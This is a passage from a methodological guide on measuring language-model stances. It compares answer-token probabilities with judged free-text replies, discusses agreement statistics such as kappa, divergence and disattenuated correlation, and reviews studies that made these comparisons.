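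The result also depends on which model simulates the user. When a model had taken a side in debate with an undecided user, Nogueira and colleagues had a simulated user argue the opposite side. The model changed sides in 71.0% of conversations when Claude Opus 4.6 played this user, and in 58.6% when Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, did. Even with the same simulated user, repeating the whole conversation gave the same label only 79.1% of the time.

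The first reply to a plain prompt is better than later turns for comparison with a logit reading, because no conversation precedes a logit reading either. Later turns can be used separately to measure how firmly the model holds the position.

### Checking the judge against people

A researcher has to measure a judge model's error before relying on it. As a first precaution, she can hide the subject model's name from the judge, delete any sentence in which the model names itself, and replace a loaded prompt with a plain statement of the item. The style of a reply can still reveal its source. This matters if judges favour models from their own vendor, a problem discussed in a later section.

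*Framing the Narrative* used three judge models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) to score each open-ended reply from 1 to 5, and took the median as the reply's score. The judges were not shown which model wrote the reply or which version of the prompt it answered. Three members of the research team then scored 200 of the replies, 20 per topic.

| Comparison on the 200 replies | Correlation (r) | Same score | Within one point | Same side or both neutral |
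|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human, average pair | 0.77 | 54.5% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| Judge with judge, average pair | 0.79 | 64.8% | 91.8% | 78.7% |
| Human median with judge median | 0.85 | 64.0% | 95.0% | 80.5% |

The three annotators disagreed about which side a reply took in roughly a quarter of cases, so no judge could have matched every annotator on every reply. One annotator agreed less with the other two, apparently because that person tended to mark hedged replies as neutral. The invented reply involves the same choice between 3 and 4, and a rule for conditional support might have settled many of these cases.

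All 200 replies in the human check came from open-weight models. On replies from the three closed models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), pairs of judges chose the same side 39.7% to 57.8% of the time, compared with 70.2% to 78.1% for open-weight models. The human check therefore doesn't cover the replies on which the judges agreed least. A validation sample should include replies from every subject model, with extra hedged replies if they are rare.

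The choice of judge affects some statistics more than others. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recomputed their average wording effects with each judge alone, and the results differed from the panel's by only 0.09 points on average. But when they counted how often a change of terms moved an open-weight model's reply to the other side, the rate was 7.8% with one judge and 20.5% with another. Small differences in where judges put the neutral point largely cancel when one mean is subtracted from another, but not when counting replies that cross that point.

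The same study also had the models generate multiple-choice answers, so it compares forced choice with free text but doesn't use logits. For the seven open-weight models, the multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases. Judge error may have lowered these figures, since the judges and the people agreed on only 80.5% of replies. The loaded prompts may have raised them, because a slanted term pushes both answers the same way.

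### Why agreement among judges is not accuracy

If three judges all give the hedged reply a 4, they agree perfectly but are all wrong under the rubric. Taking their median removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but not errors they share, and models trained on similar text may well share some.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show that a judge can be highly consistent but inaccurate. They tested 21 judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again. Yet the win rate of the response shown first was 19 percentage points away from 50%, and on a set of questions with objectively correct answers, the judge's agreement with the reference labels was only 0.289 after correction for chance. Norman and colleagues compared each judge with itself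 and with reference labels, so extending the point to agreement between judges is an inference, but a shared preference for the first response would also make two judges agree.

Raw percentage agreement with human labels can also mislead. If 80% of replies are neutral, a judge that labels everything neutral matches the human coders 80% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement is zero. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, the best of the 21 judges matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, was only 0.511.

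Chance agreement can't explain that whole gap. Even if guessing matched half the time, 84.9% would become a kappa of about 0.70 after correction for chance. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. Neutral replies in stance coding are similar to ties, and a validation that drops them can make a judge look far better than it is on hedged text. The agreement figure therefore has to include the neutral and refusal labels.

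A good score on a general benchmark doesn't replace this check either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second to last on the questions with objective answers.

### Using the judge's own probabilities

The judge is also a language model, so the researcher can read the probabilities it gives to the labels, as with a subject model. Suppose it gives the hedged reply a 3 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45. The top label is 3 and the mean is 3.45. For a reply that leans the other way, with 0.55 on 3 and 0.45 on 2, the top label is still 3 but the mean is 2.55, so the top label alone would not distinguish the two replies.

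This loss doesn't average out when a model hedges in the same direction every time. Five replies like the first would have an average top label of 3.0 and an average mean of 3.45. If 9 of 20 human coders would give such a reply a 4 and the rest a 3, their average is also 3.45. The top label has the best chance of matching one coder exactly. The mean has the smallest expected squared error, so it suits a study that reports average scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, 2025) found that the mean did better than the top label when judges rated the quality of texts, and that having the judge reason first can narrow the distribution and often makes the results worse.

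The mean helps only if the judge's uncertainty reflects real ambiguity in the text. If the rubric clearly makes the reply a 3, the 0.45 on 4 is a mistake, and averaging moves the score towards 4. The judge may also favour certain digits, as subject models do. Refusals aren't on the scale, so the researcher removes the probability of R, reports it separately, and rescales the rest before computing the mean. If the judge's provider doesn't return log probabilities, she can sample the judge's labels and average them, as with a subject model.

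## Computing agreement between the two readings

Two readings of the same items can agree in several senses, and each sense has its own statistic. Suppose a researcher has put 100 items to one model and reduced each reading to support, neutral or oppose. In this invented table, the rows are the logit reading and the columns the free-text reading:

| Logit reading | Free text: support | Free text: neutral | Free text: oppose | Total |
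|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 32 | 16 | 2 | 50 |
| Neutral | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Oppose | 2 | 16 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 40 | 25 | 100 |

The usual statistics give very different impressions of these data:

| Question | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the readings give the same stance? | Match rate | 62% |
| How far does that exceed chance? | Cohen's kappa | 0.45 |
| Does one reading lean further toward support? | Difference in mean score | 0.00 |
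| Do both readings use each label equally often? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.09 |
| Do the readings put the items in the same order? | Spearman's rank correlation | 0.68 |

The difference in mean score and the rank correlation need numbers, so support counts as 1, neutral as 0 and oppose as −1.

### Match rate and Cohen's kappa

The match rate $p_o$ is the share of items with the same label in both readings. Here it is (32 + 8 + 22)/100, or 62%.

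Two unrelated readings would also match on some items. To find how many, the researcher multiplies the share of items with a given label in one reading by its share in the other, and adds up the products. If $a_k$ is the share of label $k$ in the logit reading and $b_k$ its share in the free-text reading, chance agreement is

$$p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k = 0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.315$$

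Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.62 - 0.315}{1 - 0.315} \approx 0.45$$

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the labels are distributed. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who graded the eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 were "fit". When the researchers altered the data so that the agreed grades split 27 to 26, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can be low for the same reason when a model opposes nearly every item. Rare labels affect other coefficients less. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question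 in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.846. No coefficient replaces the full table, which is short and lets readers compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

The row and column totals also limit kappa. The logit reading has 10 neutral items and the free-text reading has 40, so at most 70 of the 100 items could match, which caps kappa at 0.56. The gap between that cap and 1 comes entirely from differences in how often the two readings assign each label.

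Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike. On a five-point scale, that makes a 4 against a 5 as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of items in row $i$ and column $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the distance between the two labels. For the 100 items, $\kappa_w$ is 0.56 with plain distances and 0.66 with squared ones, so anyone reporting $\kappa_w$ has to state which weights they used. Near misses matter because they can make up most of the disagreement. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, the human coders gave the same score to 56% of replies, with a kappa of 0.43, but were within one point of each other on 95%.

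Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are several judges or missing labels. For two raters with unordered labels and none missing, it is usually close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha pools the labels of both readings to estimate chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the two as equivalent in this case. Alpha is 0.42 in the table above.

### Neutral answers can decide the headline

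Of the 38 mismatches, 34 involve a neutral label. The other four have support in one reading and opposition in the other. If the researcher drops every item with a neutral label in either reading, 58 items remain. The readings match on 54 of these, or 93%, and kappa is 0.86.

She could also have dropped neutral items from one reading only. Without the 40 items that are neutral in free text, the match rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Without the 10 that are neutral in the logit reading, it is 54 out of 90, or 60%. The same data can therefore give match rates ranging from 60% to 93%, depending on how neutral items are handled.

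The 93% match rate covers only the 58 items on which both readings take a side, while the 62% covers all 100. Someone who wants to know whether the logit reading predicts the text users will see needs the other 42 items as well. The logit reading takes a side on 90 items. The free text takes the same side on 54 of those, no side on 32 and the opposite side on 4. A report should give both match rates and the number of items used to compute each.

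### Shifts in the mean and in the distribution

To find out whether one reading is more supportive, the researcher subtracts the logit score $l_i$ from the free-text score $f_i$ for each item and averages the differences:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (f_i - l_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. In the table both readings have a mean of 0.10, so $\bar{d}$ is zero, with a standard error of 0.07. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.12, because it ignores that both come from the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions.

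The human-rights study tests such differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. On these 100 items, that test would also show no significant shift, because the moves toward support and toward opposition cancel exactly. The readings still disagree on 38 items, so a shift of zero is not evidence that they agree.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares whole distributions. It measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with shares $p_k$ and $q_k$,

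$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + q_k}{2}$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.09 for the table's row and column totals. Some software uses natural logarithms, which would give 0.06, or returns the square root, which would give 0.30, so the report should state which version it uses.

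Comparing totals doesn't show whether the two readings agree on each item. If each reading supports half the items, the divergence between their totals is zero, even if they support opposite halves. The researcher can instead compute the divergence for each item, between the answer-token probabilities and the labels of the sampled replies, and average over the items. This method needs many replies per item. If both readings of an item had a true 50–50 split between two labels, five replies would still give an average divergence of about 0.05, because five replies can't split evenly.

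The divergence also ignores the order of the labels. It is 1 whether every answer moves from 4 to 5 or from 1 to 5. For ordered scales, Ahnert and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the table, this distance is 0.30, because 15 items would have to move from support to neutral and 15 from oppose to neutral.

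### Rank correlation within a model and across models

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether two sets of scores put things in the same order. The researcher ranks the items by each reading and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, giving tied items their average rank. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Three labels produce a lot of ties, so expected scores and mean judge scores are better inputs than labels.

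Within one model, a high rank correlation means that the items the model supports most in the logit reading also tend to be those it supports most in free text. It doesn't measure whether the two readings give the same scores. If every free-text score were one point below the logit score, the correlation would be 1 and the match rate could be zero. The correlation also depends on which items are included. Adding twenty items on which any model would take the obvious side usually raises it without improving either reading on the contested items.

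A leaderboard needs a different calculation. Each model gets one mean score per reading, and the researcher correlates these scores across models. The models are now the data points. With six models, the number whose log probabilities the human-rights study could request, a correlation says very little. The usual 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n - 3}}\right)$$

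For $r = 0.80$ and $n = 6$, it runs from −0.03 to 0.98. With 30 models it would run from 0.62 to 0.90.

Six models can be ranked in 720 orders. If two leaderboards are identical except that the first and third models are swapped, Spearman's correlation is 0.77. A random order does at least that well in 37 of the 720 cases, about 5%. More items make each model's score more precise but don't add models, and models from one vendor may not be independent cases. With six models, printing both rankings and each model's difference between readings, with an interval for each difference, is more informative than a correlation.

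### The ceiling that reliability sets

Random error in either reading pulls the correlation between them toward zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in a reading's scores that would recur if the researcher repeated it. If the errors in the two readings are unrelated,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_L \times \text{rel}_F}$$

where $\text{rel}_L$ and $\text{rel}_F$ are the reliabilities of the logit and free-text readings. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, the square root is 0.75. Two readings that measured exactly the same thing would therefore be expected to correlate at only 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.56 has to be judged against that ceiling, and dividing by it gives the corrected correlation:

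$$r_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{0.56}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.75$$

(The ceiling and the corrected value coincide only because 0.56 happens to be the product of the two reliabilities.)

The researcher can estimate the reliability of each reading from her own data by splitting it into two halves. For the logit reading, she correlates the item scores from the original option order with those from the reversed order. For free text, she correlates the mean item scores from two separate batches of replies. The final score averages both halves, so it is more reliable than either, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability as $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.54 between option orders gives a reliability of 0.70, and one of 0.67 between batches gives 0.80.

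This estimate counts only differences between the two halves as error. It therefore counts a judge's consistent mistakes as reliable signal, unless a different judge that doesn't share those mistakes scores the second half.

Sampling more replies per item reduces the bias in the observed correlation, while adding items only makes the estimate more precise. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) warn in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* that psychological tests with many people but few trials per person will give researchers high confidence in a badly biased correlation. Here, items correspond to people and sampled replies to trials. If the free-text reliability of 0.80 came from five replies per item, twenty replies would raise it to about 0.94 and the observed correlation from 0.56 to about 0.61, without any change in the model. Doubling the number of items would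 only narrow the interval around 0.56.

### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive what happens when part of the error is common to both measurements. If each reading has its own error with variance $u$ and a common error with variance $s$, both relative to the variance of the true scores,

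$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} + s}{1 + u + s}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.40, and $u$ and $s$ are both 0.3. The common error could come from loaded terms in the items that shift the logit and free-text answers in the same direction. The observed correlation would then be 0.44. Repeating the readings with the same wording reproduces the common error, so each reliability appears to be 0.81, and the correction raises the correlation to 0.54, even further from the true value.

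The correction is also unstable when the readings are noisy. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, the maximum possible correlation. A corrected value above 1 usually means that the reliabilities are too low or the data too few. Capping it at 1 and reporting perfect agreement would hide the problem.

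The reliabilities are themselves estimates, and the common interval for a corrected correlation treats them as known. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, adds their uncertainty:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_r^2}{\text{rel}_L\,\text{rel}_F} + \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{r^2}{\text{rel}_L\,\text{rel}_F} \left( \frac{s_L^2}{\text{rel}_L^2} + \frac{s_F^2}{\text{rel}_F^2} \right)$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, and $s_r$, $s_L$ and $s_F$ are the standard errors of the correlation and the two reliabilities. If all three are estimated from 100 items, the corrected correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.94. If the reliabilities came from a 20-item pilot instead, the interval would run from 0.51 to 0.99, and the data could hardly distinguish moderate from perfect agreement.

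The corrected value also estimates how well the two readings would agree without measurement error, which real readings always have. For a researcher who plans to predict replies from the logit reading as it stands, the observed 0.56 is the better guide. It makes sense to report both values, along with the reliabilities of the two readings.

### Choices to fix before looking at the results

The neutral rule alone can move the match rate from 62% to 93%, so the researcher should write down her rules, her main statistic and any correction for multiple tests before she compares the readings. The human-rights study, for example, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 11 when it tests 11 models.

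Collapsing the five-point scale to three points can change the recorded stance. In the reversed order of the earlier city example, "neutral" was the most probable of the five answers, at 40%. If the researcher merges "disagree" with "strongly disagree" before she picks the top answer, opposition also has 40%, and the result is a tie. Similarly, a mean judge score of 3.4 could count as neutral or as support. The researcher has to use the same cut-offs for both readings and keep the order of merging and picking fixed.

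A free-text refusal has no automatic counterpart in the logit reading, because rescaling always produces a stance. One option is to treat the logit reading as a non-answer when valid mass is below a set level, such as 0.5, and add a fourth row and column to the table for non-answers. Another is to leave out refused items and report how many there were. If the model had refused 20 further items in free text, counting them as mismatches would lower the match rate from 62% to 52%. Ahnert and colleagues count invalid answers as wrong when they score individual predictions, but when they compare distributions, they exclude any set-up with more than 10% invalid answers.

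With five free-text replies per item, the researcher can take the mean score, take the most common label, or compare each reply with the logit reading. The mean suits correlations and shifts, and the most common label suits the match rate, though it hides how divided the replies were. Comparing single replies lowers the match rate when the replies vary. For example, if a model supports an item in 60% of replies and is neutral in 40%, two of its replies match only 52% of the time. The match rate between two batches of free text is therefore a useful baseline for the match rate between free text and logits.

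**Paraphrases.** One hundred items may really be 20 questions in five wordings each. If a model's readings agree on one wording, they will probably agree on the others, so the set holds less information than 100 separate questions. With $m$ wordings per question and a correlation $c$ between the outcomes for wordings of the same question, the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)c}$$

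For $c = 0.6$, 100 rows give about as much information as 29 independent rows, so the margin of error around the 62% grows from about 10 percentage points to about 18.

### Bootstrapping over items

The *bootstrap* produces an interval for any of these statistics by resampling the data:

1. Draw 100 items at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep everything that belongs to an item together, including both readings, all option orders and every sampled reply.
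3. Recompute the statistic on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

If there are paraphrases, the researcher draws whole questions in the first step and keeps all their wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this because paraphrases of a question aren't independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Drawing single replies would be a mistake for the same reason, since five replies to each of 100 items still count as only 100 items. The *evalci* paper (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, notes that treating repeated samples as independent understates the true error.

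For the table above, the 95% interval is about 52% to 72% for the match rate and about 0.31 to 0.58 for kappa. A margin of 5 percentage points on the match rate would require about 360 independent items. The 93% figure is based on only 58 items, so it needs its own interval, which is roughly 84% to 97%. To compare agreement in two models, the researcher draws the same items for both in each bootstrap round and computes the difference. With fewer than about 20 separate questions, even a correct bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. In that case, the researcher needs to add questions rather than more wordings or replies.

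## What studies comparing logit and free-text readings found

Four studies set answer-token probabilities against generated text on survey questions or similar items. They differ a good deal in what they use as text:

| Study | Token-probability side | Text side | Options in the text prompt | Who or what labels the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | First-token probabilities of the letters | Reply to the same multiple-choice prompt | Yes | A classifier trained for the task |
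| Shen and colleagues | Letter probabilities, and perplexity of the whole answer | Ten sampled replies to the same prompt | Yes | Software that looks for the label |
| Ahnert and colleagues | Three first-token methods | Prose that predicts a person's answer | No | The model that wrote the prose |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Probabilities of "1" to "5", or ten sampled numbers | One paragraph on whether an action is acceptable | No | GPT-4.1 |

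When the text prompt lists the options, the model's written answer is closer to a forced choice than to free text. Only the human-rights study compares a logit reading with free prose about the model's own position.

### How often the written answer differs from the top letter

Wang, Ma and colleagues selected 414 OpinionQA questions that ask for views on public issues, leaving out those about the respondent's own life. They tested six open models: three sizes of Llama 2 chat, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered every question with the options shuffled into ten different orders, under each of four instructions. They compared the most probable option letter at the start of the reply with the option chosen in the written reply. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, they included "Refused" among the possible answers when reading the letter probabilities.

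The most probable letter and the written answer differed on 66.2% of questions in Llama 2 7B and on 13.3% in Llama 2 70B. Refusals explain part of this, because a written refusal counts as a mismatch unless the letter for "Refused" was also the most probable. The 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the time and the 70B model less than 10%. A considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusal.

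Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, while an example answer usually increased it. When the prompt contained a sample question with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. Because the researchers shuffled the options, C stood for something different each time. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the example distorted the letter probabilities much more than the written answers.

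Searching the replies for a letter gave the right label only 55% of the time, so the researchers needed another method. Mistral 7B, used as a judge without examples, was right 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled replies, it was right 99% of the time. Most of these replies name an option, which makes them easy to classify, so the same accuracy can't be assumed for a judge that reads free prose. The 35% accuracy before fine-tuning is a reason to distrust small judge models that nobody has checked.

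Some of the mismatch may also come from reading probabilities at the wrong token. *My Answer is C* reads them from the first token, which in Llama 2 chat models is a space. However, Wang, Hu and colleagues found in their follow-up, *Look at the Text*, that using the second token instead made the answers only slightly more robust.

A mismatch on an opinion question doesn't show which reading is wrong, but exam questions have correct answers to check against. On these, the text was usually more accurate where the two readings often disagreed. On MMLU, the exam benchmark that popularised the letter method, the two readings of Llama 2 7B differed on 51.4% of questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 41.0% for its text and 34.9% for its letters. The readings of Gemma 7B differed on 56.8% of questions, and in the follow-up, accuracy was 50.8% for text and 30.2% for letters. For Mistral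 7B v0.2, the readings differed on only 10.2%, and the two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

Llama 2 7B's accuracy scores from logits and from text were only six points apart, so comparing them misses most of the disagreement on individual questions. The model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so the text reading gave no usable answers there. Those questions are closer to opinion items than most of the exam.

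### Whether written answers are steadier

Wang, Ma and colleagues used entropy to measure how much each answer varied across the ten option orders, with lower values meaning steadier answers. Llama 2 7B scored 1.19 for letters and 0.41 for text under the loosest instruction, and 0.85 and 0.44 under the strictest. Text was steadier than letters in most models, but the two were about level in Mistral 7B v0.1, and letters were steadier in Mixtral.

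Refusals probably make the free-text answers look more consistent here than they are. A model that declines in all ten orders has an entropy of zero, and Llama 2 7B declined about half the time, so its consistency may partly come from repeated refusals.

On exam questions, Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the text's advantage over letter probabilities grew as the two disagreed more often. In Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, where they disagreed more than half the time, the text had less option-order bias than even letter probabilities corrected with PriDe.

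Shen and colleagues got a less clear result on value questions. They tested ten instruction-tuned open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, plus base versions of some, on 206 items from the World Values Survey. When they changed the style of the prompt, neither the letter readings nor the text readings were consistently steadier. When they changed the order or labels of the options, the text readings were steadier in the Llama and Qwen models. Larger models were steadier by every method. In some cases, counting "A" with a space in front instead of "A" changed more than half of the answers, so the main results count both.

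The perplexity of the whole answer was the steadiest measure overall, but part of its advantage may come from the flattening described earlier. Suppose one prompt gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.1, another gives the reverse, and each letter is followed by four tokens with probability 1. The model's preferred answer has switched from A to B, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two results is 0.41 for the letter probabilities but 0.02 for the perplexities. Shen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Perplexity gave smaller distances between prompt styles in every model, but they name only Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral as models whose answers also changed less often under it.

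Ahnert and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated survey answers from eight methods, four political surveys and ten open-weight models. They asked each question with four answer scales, which listed the options as full text or with letters or numbers, each in the original and the reversed order. Fleiss' kappa then measured how far a method agreed with itself across the four scales:

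| Method | 1–3B models | 7–8B models | 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, with all other tokens blocked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Open reply, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Plain first-token probabilities stayed unstable in the largest models, where the other methods improved most. The figures exclude set-ups with more than 10% invalid answers, a common problem with first-token methods.

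The 0.74 and 0.76 each measure one method's agreement with itself, so two methods with these scores could still give different answers to the same questions.

The 0.76 mostly measures how consistently the model classifies its own text, along with some random variation in the replies. The prompt for the open reply doesn't list the options, so changing them can't affect what the model writes. They matter only in the second step, when the same model classifies its reply. So the 0.76 also isn't evidence that free prose is unaffected by option-order bias.

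In the restricted choice method, the model fills in a fixed template, and the software blocks everything except the valid options. With greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable permitted token at each step, so this method depends on token probabilities, as a logit reading does. Its advantage over the blocked first token (0.74 against 0.53) therefore can't come from reading prose. The template and its formatting instructions are a more likely cause, which suggests that better prompts could make logit readings much steadier.

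### Whether either reading predicts anything else

Shen and colleagues point out that a method assigning equal probability to every option, whatever the question, would give perfectly steady but useless readings. They ran two further tests to find out whether their readings carry information.

In the first test, the researchers added a country to the prompt, such as Egypt or Mexico, and measured how much closer the model's answers came to that country's survey results. The answers moved closer under all three methods, except in the text of Llama 3.2 3B. Letter probabilities moved most in most models, while the text of Llama 3.1 70B and several others moved less. The researchers conclude that the text doesn't fully reflect the change in the model. They also split invalid replies equally among the options, which shrinks any movement and may contribute to this result.

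The second test comes closer to measuring behaviour. For each value question, GPT-4-turbo wrote short stories with two possible actions. In a story for a question about the importance of family, for example, someone's spouse wants to take in their elderly parents, and the person either prepares a room or suggests a care home. Each model rated both actions, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the probability that the model's value reading gave to the matching side of the question.

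Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. Free text did best in Qwen 7B and 14B, at about 0.4, but no method was best in every model. Some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. These ratings are statements about a fictional person, so they show little about what a model would do when a user asks for help. They also contain measurement error, which lowers the correlations by an unknown amount.

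Ahnert and colleagues had a different target, the answers of human respondents. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, religion and party, and asked the model, in the role of a political scientist, to predict that person's answer. They scored the predictions with the macro-averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every answer option equal weight. The table shows the estimated gain over first-token probabilities:

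| Survey | Restricted choice | Open reply, then classified |
|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| German vote, 2017 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| German vote, 2025 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Seven US attitude questions, 2021 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

On this evidence, they advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents. The advice doesn't directly apply to measuring a model's own stance. Correctly predicting how a conservative pensioner in Saxony votes doesn't show whom the model itself would support, and the method that gives the best predictions may not measure the model's position most faithfully. The gains were also small on the attitude questions, which most resemble stance items, and the gain for restricted choice on those questions was not statistically significant.

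### Free prose on human-rights trade-offs

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* uses 144 scenarios, written by GPT-4.1, in which a government restricts a right for some other purpose. In one, everyone must do three months of community service after finishing their education. The scenarios cover 24 rights, two levels of severity, and three contexts (normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster). The researchers translated them into seven other languages.

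Both prompts ask whether the action is acceptable. The scale prompt defines the scores from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and asks for the number alone. The open prompt asks for reasons in at most one paragraph. GPT-4.1 then scored the paragraphs with the same five definitions, so a 4 means the same thing in both formats. But the rubric has no code for refusals. "Neutral" includes any reply that avoids judgment, so a model that declines gets the same score as one that weighs both sides.

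Agreement between the formats depended heavily on the model. In the human-rights study, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two formats was high for Llama 3.3 70B in all eight languages and low for Qwen 2.5 72B. These models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The formats also diverged in English, which had the third-highest divergence of the eight languages, about level with Chinese. For Llama 4 Maverick, divergence was highest in English.

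Some of the divergence comes from the procedure. The log probabilities correspond to a temperature of 1, but the researchers sampled the paragraphs at 0.6, which would narrow the spread of the replies even if the model's position were the same. They also translated non-English paragraphs before judging them. In a check with a second judge, translation had little effect on the scores except in Zulu, where it moved them toward endorsement.

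To check GPT-4.1's scoring, two graduate students scored 100 of the paragraphs. GPT-4.1 gave the same score as one student on 80% and the other on 62%, and was within one point on 97% and 98%. The students matched each other on only 56%, so GPT-4.1 did at least as well as another human coder would have. But the students agreed on only 2 of GPT-4o's 11 paragraphs (18%), so the free-text result for that model depends on scores that people could hardly reproduce. All 100 paragraphs came from the six models with available log probabilities, so the check doesn't cover Claude, Gemma or Mistral. GPT-4.1 also comes from the same vendor as two of the six, a problem discussed in a later section.

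Four graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the human average on the scale, but nine did in free prose. This is the study's most striking result, though it is weaker than it seems. The first two columns of numbers below give each model's difference from the human average, with an asterisk for statistical significance. The last column subtracts one difference from the other, which cancels the human scores and leaves only the shift between formats.

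| Model | Scale minus human | Free prose minus human | Free prose minus scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.85* | +0.61 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.14 | 0.62* | +0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.04 | 0.47* | +0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.54* | +0.20 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.29 | 0.47* | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.30* | +0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.34 | 0.30* | −0.04 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.39 | 0.28* | −0.11 |
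| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.14 | −0.60* | −0.74 |

Mistral Medium 3 differed more from the human average on the scale than in free prose, but only the free-prose difference was statistically significant. This is probably because the free-prose average was based on more scores. The scale averages are all consistent with 20 scores, one whole number per scenario, and the free-prose averages with 100, from five replies per scenario. If the significance test treated those five replies as independent, it overstated the precision of the free-prose averages. The human average is also a loose standard, since the four students' own averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. The human-rights study describes this comparison as exploratory.

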